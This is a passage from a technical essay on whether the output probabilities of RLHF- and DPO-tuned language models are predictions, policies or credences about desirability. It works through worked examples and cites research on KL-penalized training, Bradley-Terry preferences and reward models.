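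A defender of conditional prediction can answer that the penalty preserves randomness from the base model, where it estimated real variation among letters. That seems right, and it means the tuned frequency combines an estimate with a choice. One contributor to an online discussion of RLHF suggested separating the two by treating the ratio π/π₀ as the agent's policy, because the penalty limits how far the agent can depart from the base model and the ratio shows where it departs and by how much. In the original biopsy example, the ratio is 2.1 for "benign" and 0.53 for "malignant". On this account, these ratios are the agent's choice, and the tuned probability of 0.63 for "benign" is the base model's estimate multiplied by 2.1.

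### The rewarded coin

Suppose a prompt asks a model to simulate a fair coin, and the base model writes "heads" half the time. A developer then fine-tunes it with a reward of 1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails". The optimal policy writes "heads" with probability 0.73 when β = 1, and with probability above 0.9999 when β = 0.1.

The training contains no evidence about coins. The same model might well answer one half if asked in a separate conversation how likely a fair coin is to land heads. So 0.73 is probably not its credence that the coin lands heads. Here the model is rewarded for the word itself, whereas in the coin test by Marks and colleagues the outcome decided which task came next, which left room for subtler explanations.

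The coin example also shows why expected reward can't elicit a credence. Expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so no choice of rewards for single flips makes one half the unique best probability, whereas log loss on a record of real flips does.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe another strictly proper rule, the Brier score, as a payment. A forecaster who announces x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. By contrast, a reward for a sampled text depends only on the text, so the reward for "heads" is the same whether the model wrote it with probability 0.5 or 0.99.

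This argument has two qualifications. First, a text can contain a number, and a developer can ask for one and grade it with the Brier score. The best reply is then the honest figure, say "70 percent", and without a KL penalty the best policy gives that reply with probability 1. The credence, if there is one, is the number stated in the text, not the probability of writing it. Second, the full objective, with the KL penalty, has a single best distribution between the extremes. For the coin this is 0.73, which matches a credence only if the developer has chosen a reward and a β that make it match.

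### An action that might be the best one

O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that tuned probabilities don't, in general, express some other credence either, such as the degree of belief that a given action is the best available. They criticize the framework in Levine's tutorial, usually called "RL as inference", which makes an action's probability of being optimal proportional to the exponential of its expected reward.

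In an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, an agent chooses among N actions over many rounds. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent starts out considering these equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1, say 0.999. The sensible plan is to try action 2 once, keep taking it if it gives +2, and otherwise switch to action 1 for good. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than one that knew action 2's reward from the start. This plan has a regret of 0 if action 2 gives +2 and 3 if it gives −2. The average of 1.5 is the lowest possible if there are enough rounds.

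The expected reward of action 2 is 0, so RL as inference gives it very little weight, even though it has an even chance of being the best action. With 100 actions and β = 1, an agent following the formula picks action 2 about once in 270 rounds. In nearly 99 percent of rounds it picks one of the 98 slightly inferior actions, none of which can be the best. (β here is the inverse of O'Donoghue and colleagues' β.)

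Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, selects each action with a probability equal to the agent's current probability that the action is best. In this problem its average regret is 2, however many actions there are. The regret of soft Q-learning, a standard RL-as-inference algorithm, grows in proportion to N even at the most favorable setting. The randomness in Thompson sampling expresses a credence and disappears once the agent has learned the reward for action 2, while the randomness in soft Q-learning remains at a fixed β.

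The same difference appeared in a harder problem called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and drops one row at each step, moving either left with no penalty or right with a small one. The only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must move right every time to reach it. Thompson sampling worked on large grids where soft Q-learning failed, both with lookup tables and with small neural networks.

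O'Donoghue and colleagues also propose a fix, K-learning, which averages the exponentials of the possible rewards instead of taking the exponential of their average. For action 2 at β = 0.1, it uses the average of exp(20) and exp(−20) in place of exp(0). With 100 actions, this raises the probability of choosing action 2 from less than one in two million to 99 percent. That probability still differs from the agent's credence that action 2 is the best, which is 50 percent, but it now depends on the agent's uncertainty.

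The formula for π* has the same gap. If two answers have equal expected rewards, it multiplies their original probabilities by the same factor, even if the developer knows exactly how raters respond to one and has no idea how they will respond to the other. This is good evidence that a tuned probability is not a credence that a text is the best one. It is not evidence against the conditional-prediction reading, which concerns a different proposition. O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that RL-as-inference algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

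### Do tuned models still predict tokens?

A participant in another online discussion applied the negative half of the policy reading to GPT models, arguing that they no longer predict tokens after fine-tuning. On this view, a higher number after fine-tuning means a *better* continuation, in some opaque sense that depends on the fine-tuning, though ordinary probability may still play a part. The participant made the same claim about supervised fine-tuning, and added that we know fairly exactly what a base model optimizes for but not what a tuned model optimizes for.

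Someone replied that we know exactly what developers optimize both models for, which is log loss for the base model and an estimate of reward for the tuned one, but we don't know what either model is itself optimizing, if anything. The first participant then said that base models learn from vast quantities of text, so they are probably good at prediction, whereas fine-tuning uses a comparatively tiny number of judgments from biased raters. This is a reason to trust tuned models less, but it doesn't make their outputs a different kind of quantity. Another participant mostly agreed with the original point, but sometimes found it helpful to think of a tuned model as a warped predictor whose departures from the base model might in principle reveal its goals.

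The claim about supervised fine-tuning looks mistaken, because that stage uses log loss, as pretraining does. "Better" doesn't fit the formula well either, because at β = 2 the tuned biopsy model gives "benign" a probability of 0.46, lower than "malignant", even though raters approve "benign" four times as often.

In a related exchange, one commenter said that it makes much more sense to interpret a network's outputs as a probability distribution if the network was trained with a proper scoring rule. The reply was that the network outputs a probability distribution either way, over next tokens or over actions. That is true, but it doesn't help decide whether the distribution expresses a belief.

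### What would make a probability a credence

Any list of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1 obeys the probability axioms. The last layer of a language model turns its scores into such a list, however the model was trained. The axioms are therefore satisfied by a base model, a tuned model and an untrained network with random parameters, as well as by the weighted die.

Herrmann and Levinstein set a harder test, with four standards for calling a representation inside a network belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence here applies to sentences, so a paraphrase should get the same degree of belief as the original, and degrees of belief should be consistent across "and" and "not". The last layer doesn't guarantee this. It makes the probabilities of all next tokens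 sum to 1 after a single prompt, but a model could still answer "yes" with probability 0.6 both to "Was it benign?" and to "Was it malignant?". They argue that even this stronger coherence isn't enough alone, because other properties have it too, such as being what most Westerners believe.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two accounts of what credences are. Mentalists hold that they are real psychological states that combine with desires to cause behavior. Behaviorists treat them as a way of describing preferences: if an agent's preferences are consistent enough, we can represent it as maximizing expected utility with certain credences. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally have the mentalist account in mind.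 They themselves find it plausible that these models have credences in this sense, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

They also doubt that the frequency of an answer reveals a credence. One reason is temperature, a setting that users choose when they generate text. A temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so the biopsy model's 0.63 becomes 0.75 at T = 0.5 and 0.57 at T = 2. If the model has a credence, it is presumably in the network's parameters, which the user's setting doesn't alter. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all tokens, including the unlikely ones. This recovers the frequency that training produced. In a reward-tuned model, however, that frequency already depends on β, which works like a temperature on the reward alone, and sampling at T = 1 doesn't remove that dependence.

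Another difficulty is that output probabilities belong to tokens, whereas credences belong to propositions. If we ask a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and take the probability of "Yes" as its credence, we ignore the probability of "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens doesn't work either, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". We could divide that sum by the total probability of "yes", "no" and their synonyms, but this ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question. The result also changes with the wording of the question. Keeling and Street conclude that it is at best unclear what principle could connect output probabilities to credences.

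The conditional-prediction reading avoids this problem because its proposition, that "benign" comes next in an approved letter, is about tokens. Keeling and Street grant that talk of confidence would be plausible as shorthand for output probabilities if it were only ever about which token comes next. But they say it would then not attribute a mental state to the model.

### Evidence, use and accuracy

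We expect a credence to respond to evidence. Suppose the letter also reports a second test, with a result five times as probable if the growth is benign, and suppose that raters' approval does not depend on it. The base and tuned odds of "benign" both rise by a factor of five, from 3:7 to 15:7 and from 12:7 to 60:7, so the tuned probability rises from 0.63 to 0.90. In the rewarded coin example, the optimum at β = 1 likewise rises from 0.73 to 0.84 if the prompt describes a coin that lands heads two times in three. A number can therefore respond to evidence in the right proportion without being a credence about the coin. But this response does show that tuned frequencies can carry the base model's information, which describing them only as choices leaves out.

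The probability rose from 0.30 to 0.63 during tuning with no new evidence about the tissue, which looks like a clear failure to respond only to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein would be cautious about calling it one. They regard rules for how beliefs should change over time as less widely accepted than rules for beliefs at one time, and they hesitate to demand consistency while training is changing the network's parameters.

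We would have stronger evidence that a tuned probability is a credence if the model also used it in other decisions. If 0.73 were the model's credence in heads, we would expect the model to spend 70 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that betting works on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. They propose using a probe instead. A probe is a separate model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Researchers can then alter that activity so that a true sentence registers as false, and check whether the output gets worse. For example, a model that recommended an umbrella for a walk in the rain might now recommend a newspaper.

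They also point out that a truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would write different things, because the output depends on more than belief. This supports the policy reading. If the network has a credence about the biopsy, that credence may be one cause of the 0.63 without being equal to it.

Probes are not yet reliable enough to find such a credence. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had identified true statements with over 80 percent accuracy. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences. Keeling and Street suggest that a probe could instead be detecting desires that happen to correlate with truth, and this is hard to dismiss for a network trained on reward.

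The two readings differ most clearly on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein would grade a candidate credence with a strictly proper scoring rule, on questions with settled answers that the model should know. By that standard, 0.73 for heads on a fair coin is a mistake, even though it is the best possible output under the training objective. But Herrmann and Levinstein also warn against inferring what a system represents from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about some things because doing so helped. Similarly, a network could represent the coin as fair and still write "heads" 73 percent of the time. The argument from scoring rules shows that the 73 percent is not a report of the network's credence, but it leaves open whether the network has one.

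### One number with two roles

A choice frequency can also be a prediction. A baker might make 63 white loaves in every hundred because she expects 63 percent of her orders to be for white bread. That share is her choice, and it matches her forecast. If she then bakes more white bread because it has become more profitable, the share is still a choice but no longer a forecast.

With log approval as the reward and β = 1, the biopsy letter is like the baker's original arrangement. The best policy's frequency of "benign" equals the share of approved letters that say "benign". The two readings also agree about errors, because a policy falls short of the objective's maximum by exactly its KL divergence from the right prediction. The policy reading correctly describes what the model does here, but it gives no reason to reject the conditional prediction.

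By contrast, we can read the rewarded coin's 0.73 as a prediction only if we imagine a filter that passes every "heads" and 37 percent of "tails", so that 73 percent of the flips that pass are heads. Nobody runs such a filter. Any model that generates text has choice frequencies, but a conditional prediction can be right or wrong about the world only if its condition actually happens to some texts and not others.

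## Third view: tuned probabilities are credences about what is desirable

Reward training gives a model new information about which letters raters approve. So when the probability of "benign" rises from 0.30 to 0.63, we can naturally read 0.63 as a degree of belief that "benign" is the better continuation, or the one a rater would approve. People read tuned models this way when they say a model gave an answer because it thought that answer was best.

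Fine-tuning does add information about what is desirable, as this view holds. But the optimum π* combines that information with the base model's probabilities, so we usually have to separate the two to get a credence about desirability.

### Two conditional probabilities

In the filtering example, raters approved 380 letters, including 240 of the 300 "benign" ones. The share of "benign" letters that were approved is therefore 240/300, or 0.80, and the share of approved letters that were "benign" is 240/380, or 0.63.

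| Number | Notation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | π₀(x) | How often does a letter with this opening say "benign"? |
| 0.80 | p(O\|x) | If a letter says "benign", how likely is a rater to approve it? |
| 0.63 | p(x\|O) | If a rater approved a letter, how likely is it to say "benign"? |

The tuned model outputs p(x|O), the probability of a text given that it is good, but the desirability reading requires p(O|x), the probability that a given text is good. In *BRAIN*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) train language models toward p(x|O) and call p(O|x) the "goodness" of an output.

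The approval probabilities can change while the tuned probability stays the same. If stricter raters approved "benign" letters with probability 0.4 and "malignant" letters with probability 0.1, the tuned probability of "benign" would still be 0.63, because only the ratio of the approval probabilities matters. Someone who read 0.63 as the chance that a "benign" letter is approved would underestimate how often the original raters approve one and overestimate how often the stricter raters do.

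Synonyms cause a different problem. Suppose the base model writes "benign" and "harmless" with probability 0.15 each, and raters approve either word with probability 0.80. The optimum gives each of these words 0.32 and "malignant" 0.37. "Malignant" is now the most probable word, though raters approve it only a quarter as often as either alternative. A credence about approval shouldn't depend on how many synonyms a word has.

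### What the ratio to the base model measures

Bayes' rule for a single text is

π*(x) = π₀(x)·p(O|x) / p(O)

where p(O) is the average probability of approval over everything the base model writes, 0.38 in the example. Dividing by π₀(x) and taking logarithms gives

log π*(x) − log π₀(x) = log p(O|x) − log p(O)

The left side is the change that tuning makes to the text's log probability. The right side compares the text's chance of approval with the average for the base model's texts. For "benign", 0.63/0.30 = 2.1 = 0.80/0.38. For "malignant", 0.37/0.70 = 0.53 = 0.20/0.38. This ratio contains the posterior's information about desirability. Synonyms don't change it, so "benign" and "harmless" each still have a ratio of 2.1.

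A contributor to the RLHF discussion proposed treating these same ratios as the agent's policy. Because of the identity, they can also be interpreted as comparative judgments about approval.

However, they are only comparative. Turning 2.1 back into 0.80 requires p(O), which can't be calculated from the two models' probabilities for the text. With the strict raters, p(O) is 0.19, but the ratio is still 2.1. p(O) also varies between prompts. A ratio of 2 means a 90 percent chance of approval if p(O) is 45 percent, but only 2 percent if p(O) is 1 percent. So we can use the ratio to rank answers to the same prompt, but not to determine which of two answers to different prompts is more likely to win approval.

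Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a training method built on this identity. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula for the optimum for the reward:

r(x) = β·log[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β·log Z

Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which a rater prefers text a to text b with probability exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the term β·log Z, which is the same for every answer to a prompt, cancels, leaving only terms that depend on the tuned and base models. DPO adjusts the network until the probability fits the choices raters made, without training a separate reward model. They call β·log(π/π₀) the implicit reward, and their paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

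DPO provides good support for a version of the desirability reading. It trains on the raters' choices with log loss, a strictly proper scoring rule, so with enough data and a flexible enough network it yields an accurate probability that a rater prefers one text to another. But that probability comes from the ratios of tuned to original probabilities. If raters' choices between the two biopsy letters follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the rewards from the example and β = 1, the probability that a rater prefers "benign" is 2.1/(2.1 + 0.53) = 0.80, while the tuned model writes "benign" 63 percent of the time.

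How well the implicit reward predicts preferences is less settled. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that it was less accurate than explicit reward models in five settings where the data differed from the training data, by 3 percent on average and 7 percent in the worst case. In *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models, DPO models instead did better than explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models generalize across diverse preferences, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 averaged 55.4, while several explicit reward models scored between 62 and 70. The models in *RMGAP* differ in more than the form of their reward, so that comparison is less informative than the one by Lin and colleagues.

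It is also unclear who holds this credence. Computing the ratio takes two networks, but only the tuned one generates text. The tuned network might represent the chance of approval in its internal activity, but the identity doesn't show that it does.

### When the tuned probability is itself a measure of desirability

If the base model gives every candidate text the same probability, π₀ cancels from the formula:

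π*(x) = p(O|x) / Σ p(O|x′)

The tuned probability is then the probability of approval, rescaled so that the tuned probabilities sum to 1. In the biopsy letter, a base model that wrote each word half the time would give a tuned probability of 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80. This equals p(O|x) only because the two approval probabilities sum to 1. With approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the tuned probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.4.

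If exactly one candidate is best and O is the event that the text is that candidate, the probabilities p(O|x) already sum to 1 and need no rescaling. The desirability reading is then literally correct, because π*(x) is the probability that x is the best answer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, reach the same condition by starting from the goal that a model's answers should match human preferences in proportion. If 70 percent of people prefer apples to oranges, for example, the model shouldn't favor apples 90 percent of the time. They use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which the probability that raters prefer one response to all the others is exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(x′)). The tuned model matches these probabilities when β = 1 and the base model is uniform over all valid responses. They say that with any other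 base model, the KL penalty passes on the base model's bias, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

They add that a uniform base model is practically impossible. When they drew pairs of responses from Meta's Llama-2-7B, the base model very often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length cause this. If each extra token has a probability of one half, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less probable. At β = 0.1, the longer response needs a reward about 1.4 higher to be as probable as the shorter one after tuning.

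Even perfect training can therefore leave the preferred text less probable than its rival. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how often that would happen. If a share α of raters prefers one text to another, the exact optimum multiplies the base model's odds of the first text over the second by [α/(1 − α)] to the power 1/β. For Google's Gemma 7B IT, on one set of human comparisons, the optimum would give the preferred text the higher probability in 67 percent of pairs at the least favorable β they considered and in 100 percent at the most favorable. They consider the tuned probabilities more important in practice than the ratio of tuned to base probabilities, because users receive samples from the tuned model. That is a good reason to measure the tuned probabilities, but it doesn't make them judgments of quality.

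Evaluators sometimes assume a flat base model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the base probability of every response to 1 when the base model is unavailable, so the score depends on the tuned model alone. Results in *RM-Bench* suggest that this loses a lot of information. A DPO model trained on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness judged responses with 62.1 percent accuracy when the score included the base model and 54.4 percent when it did not. For a model trained on the Nectar dataset, accuracy fell from 58.8 to 44.6 percent without the base model.

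A developer can also build the flat base into the objective by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, as Xiao and colleagues did. The optimum then matches the reward model's preferences exactly, but the trained models struggled to produce readable text, since almost all sequences of tokens are meaningless and the reward model may score them unreliably. For the small open model OPT-1.3B, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens) was about 2,340, compared with about 7 after ordinary KL-penalized training. Xiao and colleagues then applied the entropy bonus only to responses that the base model finds reasonably probable. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the divergence between the tuned model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. So developers can bring the desirability reading closer to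 true, but they still need the base model to determine which texts are candidates.

The condition can also hold for particular texts. If the base model gives two answers the same probability, the tuned odds between them equal their odds of approval, regardless of the probabilities the base model gives other texts.

The desirability reading can also hold when the base model is not flat, but both inputs to Bayes' rule then have to be about which answer is best. Suppose a doctor's credence that a patient's growth is benign rather than malignant is 0.30. A specialist who is right 80 percent of the time, whichever the truth is, then says that it is benign. By Bayes' rule, the doctor's credence rises to 0.24/0.38 = 0.63. This is a credence that "benign" is the right answer, because the doctor's 0.30 was already a credence about the right answer and the specialist's 0.80 is the chance of this verdict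 if the growth is benign. The arithmetic is the same for the tuned letter, but there the 0.30 is the base model's estimate of how often people write "benign" in such letters, and the 0.80 is the chance that the raters approve a letter with that answer.

### A posterior over policies

In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) starts with hypotheses about what is best and constructs a distribution over them. He considers an agent that moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state. Tolpin gives each deterministic policy a weight of exp(J), where J is its expected total reward, and divides by the sum of the weights to get a posterior over policies. The probability of an action in a given state is the total probability of the policies that choose it there. To act, the agent can draw a policy from the posterior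 and follow it, which Tolpin describes as a form of Thompson sampling.

In this construction, an action's probability is the credence that the preferred policy prescribes it. Tolpin holds that uncertainty remains even when the rewards are given and the best strategy can be computed, because the uncertainty concerns preferences, and the size of the rewards measures their strength. A small difference in reward expresses a weak preference and leaves the posterior spread out. In Blackjack, the best strategy, which Tolpin computed exactly, loses 0.06 of a bet per game on average, while his method, which spreads its probability over many policies, lost 0.19. Multiplying the rewards by 100 concentrated the posterior and cut the loss to 0.12.

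If one policy has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 0, the better one gets a probability of e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73, as in the Bradley-Terry model. We can read 0.73 as a credence about what someone prefers if the scale of the rewards reflects how firm those preferences are. If a developer chose the scale to make training stable, we don't have that reason to read 0.73 as a credence.

For a single choice, with β = 1 and a uniform base model, Tolpin's posterior agrees with the penalized optimum. Both give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. (Conditioning on an optimality event can give a different answer if rewards are random.) A reply to a single prompt fits this case if we count the whole text as one action. If we then replace Tolpin's uniform weighting with the base model's probabilities, we get π*. But the base model's 0.30 would have to be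 a prior credence that "benign" is the preferred word, which is the same assumption that failed in the comparison with the doctor.

The two methods give different results when the agent can return to a state. In Tolpin's example, the agent can take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait. Waiting gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the same choice; otherwise the episode ends. The two deterministic policies, always taking and always waiting, have total rewards of 1 and 0, so Tolpin's posterior gives taking a probability of 0.73, regardless of how likely waiting is to return the agent to the choice.

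The optimum with an entropy bonus is a single random policy that takes the reward with probability 0.55. The policy draws a new action on every visit, so an agent that waits now may return and take the reward later, and returning also earns it more of the entropy bonus. Waiting is therefore worth 0.80, and exp(1)/[exp(1) + exp(0.80)] = 0.55. If waiting led back to the same choice 90 percent of the time, the probability of taking the reward would be 0.22. The agent would then usually wait, although Tolpin's credence that taking is the preferred action would still be 0.73.

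Something similar happened when Tolpin trained agents to cross a small grid. The agent with the entropy bonus tended to push against the edges, where moving has no useful effect, so randomness does little harm. Tolpin's method avoided this because a deterministic policy that pushes against an edge keeps pushing until the agent slips.

A language model never returns to an earlier state within a single text, because the text keeps growing, but an agent returns to one when it retries a task after deleting the record of its earlier attempts. The penalized optimum's action probabilities are then not credences about which action is preferred, even with a flat base model and a well-chosen reward scale.

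### Does "good" mean more than "approved"?

A skeptic can accept all of this and still object to the word "desirable". If O is the event that a rater approves, then p(O|x) is a prediction about whether the rater will approve of x, and calling it a credence about goodness adds nothing.

Pandey and colleagues' method illustrates the objection. They prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the base model conditioned on goodness is the same distribution as the KL-penalized optimum. But they obtain the relative goodness of two outputs from a reward model trained on raters' comparisons. We could replace "good" with "preferred by raters" throughout without changing any equation.

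The objection fails once raters can make mistakes. Suppose they approve 90 percent of good letters and 10 percent of bad ones. An approval probability of 0.80 then implies a probability of 0.875 that the letter is good, since 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80. Similarly, an approval probability of 0.20 implies a probability of 0.125. Conditioning the base model on goodness instead of approval gives

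(0.30 × 0.875) / (0.30 × 0.875 + 0.70 × 0.125) = 0.75

so "benign" gets 0.75 instead of 0.63. The choice of word changes the number, but getting the new number required error rates that the approvals alone don't provide.

The difference could also show up in behavior. Suppose the prompt includes a pathology report with a diagnosis of malignancy, which the raters can't see. A model that predicts approval should ignore the report, while a model with a credence about which letter is accurate should follow it. If the training prompts contained no such reports, both models could have earned the same reward in training. The skeptic is therefore right that, with approval as the reward, the formula supports only a credence about approval. Whether a particular network has also learned something about goodness depends on how it generalizes, and we can answer that clearly only if we can say what makes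 a letter good apart from the raters' approval.

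## Is there a real event called optimality?

If 0.63 is a credence conditional on O, then O has to be an event that could happen, and we can't tell from the posterior alone which event it is. Levine notes that his uniform prior over actions loses no generality, because one can move any other prior into the reward. In the biopsy letter, we could likewise give each word a prior of one half and let O have a probability of 0.24 given "benign" and 0.14 given "malignant", and the result would again be 0.63. Several events fit the formula, and each makes 0.63 a credence in a different proposition, so anyone who reads 0.63 as a conditional credence has to say what the event is without relying on the formula.

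### When the weight is a probability

The definition p(O=1|x) = c·exp(r(x)/β) works only if some positive constant c keeps the right-hand side at or below 1 for every text, so the reward needs an upper bound. Korbak and colleagues assume in their appendix that the reward is always negative, "for technical reasons". The optimum π* requires only a finite Z, the condition in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), and some unbounded rewards satisfy it. For example, if rewards under the base model are normally distributed, Z is finite but no positive c makes c·exp(r/β) a valid probability for every text, so π* is a reweighted distribution that can't be obtained by conditioning on an optimality event defined this way.

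Real systems limit the length of a text, so there are finitely many texts and their rewards have a maximum. A suitable c therefore exists, but the largest one depends on that maximum, which nobody knows. Any smaller positive c also works. For the rewarded coin at β = 1, O could have probability 1 given "heads" and 0.37 given "tails", or 0.27 and 0.10. The posterior probability of heads is 0.73 in both cases, but the share of flips that are "optimal" is 68 percent in the first and 19 percent in the second. The formula doesn't determine which pair is right, which is strange for an event in the world.

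A filter that keeps each text with probability c·exp(r/β) would make O a real event, but it would need r and β as inputs, so its results would mostly reflect the developer's settings. Without such a filter, it seems clearer to call exp(r/β) a weight. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* treats it as a weight in physics terms, without using an event. The reward is negative energy, and the base model is the measure that the energy reweights.

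### Filters

A yes-or-no criterion gives the clearest real event. Let b(x) be 1 if a text meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The target is then

π*(x) = π₀(x)·b(x)/Z

where Z is the share of the base model's texts that meet the criterion. This is the distribution of the texts that survive if we discard the failures, so a posterior probability of 0.1 for a text means that one in ten survivors is that text.

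Korbak and colleagues' chatbot that must never curse is an example, but their paper prints the definition of b(x) backwards, as 1 if a text contains a curse and 0 otherwise, which would keep only the texts with curses. The correct definition gives 1 to texts without curses. Their next sentence confirms that they meant this, since it assigns probability zero to texts with curses.

Reward training on a yes-or-no criterion usually acts as a leaky filter. When an automatic verifier gives correct responses a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, as in *GIST* (2026), the optimum corresponds to a filter that passes every correct response and a fraction exp(−1/β) of the incorrect ones. Suppose the base model is right 20 percent of the time. At β = 1, the filter passes 37 percent of the wrong answers, and the optimum is right 40 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, it passes about one wrong answer in 22,000,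 and the optimum is right 99.98 percent of the time.

The leak would be realistic if the verifier made mistakes at this rate. Automatic checks are rarely wrong that often, so at β = 1 the leak comes from the developer's choice of β. As β approaches zero, the leak shrinks to zero and the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on a correct answer. Only in this limit is the reward for cat pictures that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe equivalent to conditioning on a cat. With no penalty, the equivalence also fails, because every distribution over cat pictures has the maximum reward, including one that produces the same picture every time.

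A developer can get the strict filter at any positive β by using log b(x) as the reward, which is 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a failure. In practice, a large negative number would have to replace minus infinity. The posterior is still conditioned only on passing the check. A program can pass its tests and be wrong, so tuning on test results gives a posterior over programs that pass those tests, including incorrect ones.

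Another option is to put the event into the training data. Hubinger and colleagues discuss decision transformers, models trained to predict the reward of an output before producing it. At test time the developer supplies the desired reward and the model continues from there. The training data contains many examples of the event "the label on this text was high", so the ordinary account of the base model's probabilities applies to it. The developer can also choose a particular level of reward, whereas KL-penalized training only favors more. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless developer could ask for a reward far above any in the training data, in which case the conditional probabilities would be extrapolations.

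### Beating a reference answer

Most preference data have no verifier, only raters who choose between two responses. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, turn these choices into a yes-or-no event by calling a response good if a rater would prefer it to a fixed reference response to the same prompt. Anyone can check this by asking a rater to compare the two.

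Call this event G. Their goal is a model that samples from

π₀(x)·p(G=1|x)^(1/β), divided by its sum over all texts

which is the base model conditioned on G when β = 1. The penalized optimum has this form if the number u(x) that training uses as its reward is log p(G=1|x). In the Bradley-Terry model, which we met in connection with DPO, the probability that a rater prefers x to the reference is σ(r(x) − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and r_ref is the reference's reward. Substituting this gives their first theorem. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, KL-penalized training has the desired target when the reward is

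u(x) = log σ(r(x) − r_ref)

This number is always negative, so exp(u) is a probability without further scaling. The reference also removes an ambiguity in the learned reward. Preference data determine only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 5 to every reward on one prompt without changing any predicted choice. Applying log σ directly to the reward would make the result depend on that 5, but subtracting r_ref first cancels it.

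The transformation makes a large difference for answers that nearly always beat the reference. Suppose one answer wins 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. Their Bradley-Terry rewards differ by log(999/99), so at β = 1 training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10. The transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that a person would see little difference between two answers that both nearly always beat a good reference, and that the reward model's scores probably don't distinguish them reliably either. For answers well below the reference, the two rewards are nearly equal. With either one, an answer that wins 1 percent of the time gets about ten times the boost of one that wins 0.1 percent of the time.

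By contrast, the theorem of Pandey and colleagues derives a posterior conditioned on goodness from the *raw* reward. The two results are consistent because the two papers define goodness differently. Pandey and colleagues assume that a rater prefers a to b with probability g(a)/[g(a) + g(b)], where g is the probability that a response is good. A rater would have these preferences if they picked one of the two responses at random, accepted it with probability g, and otherwise started again. On this definition, an answer that beats the reference 99.9 percent of the time is about ten times as likely to be good as one that beats it 99 percent of the time, so the second can be good with probability at most 0.1. This fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "good", but it is consistent with the preference data.

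The choice of reference connects the two definitions. Suppose raters prefer the "benign" biopsy letter to the "malignant" one 80 percent of the time, so that the rewards differ by log 4, and let β = 1. The posterior given G depends on what the letters have to beat:

| Reference letter | "Benign" beats it | "Malignant" beats it | Tuned probability of "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far worse than both | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.30 |
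| As good as the "malignant" letter | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| As good as the "benign" letter | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Beats the "benign" letter 99 percent of the time | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.63 |

The raw reward also gives 0.63. Wang and colleagues remark that if the reference answer is far better than the candidates, their transformation only adds a constant to the reward, which doesn't affect the optimum. So ordinary preference training does have an approximate event, which is that the text beats an answer that almost nothing beats. I would count this as a real event, though an awkward one, because its probabilities depend on the Bradley-Terry model holding where nearly every comparison goes the same way. Reward models are trained on few informative comparisons there.

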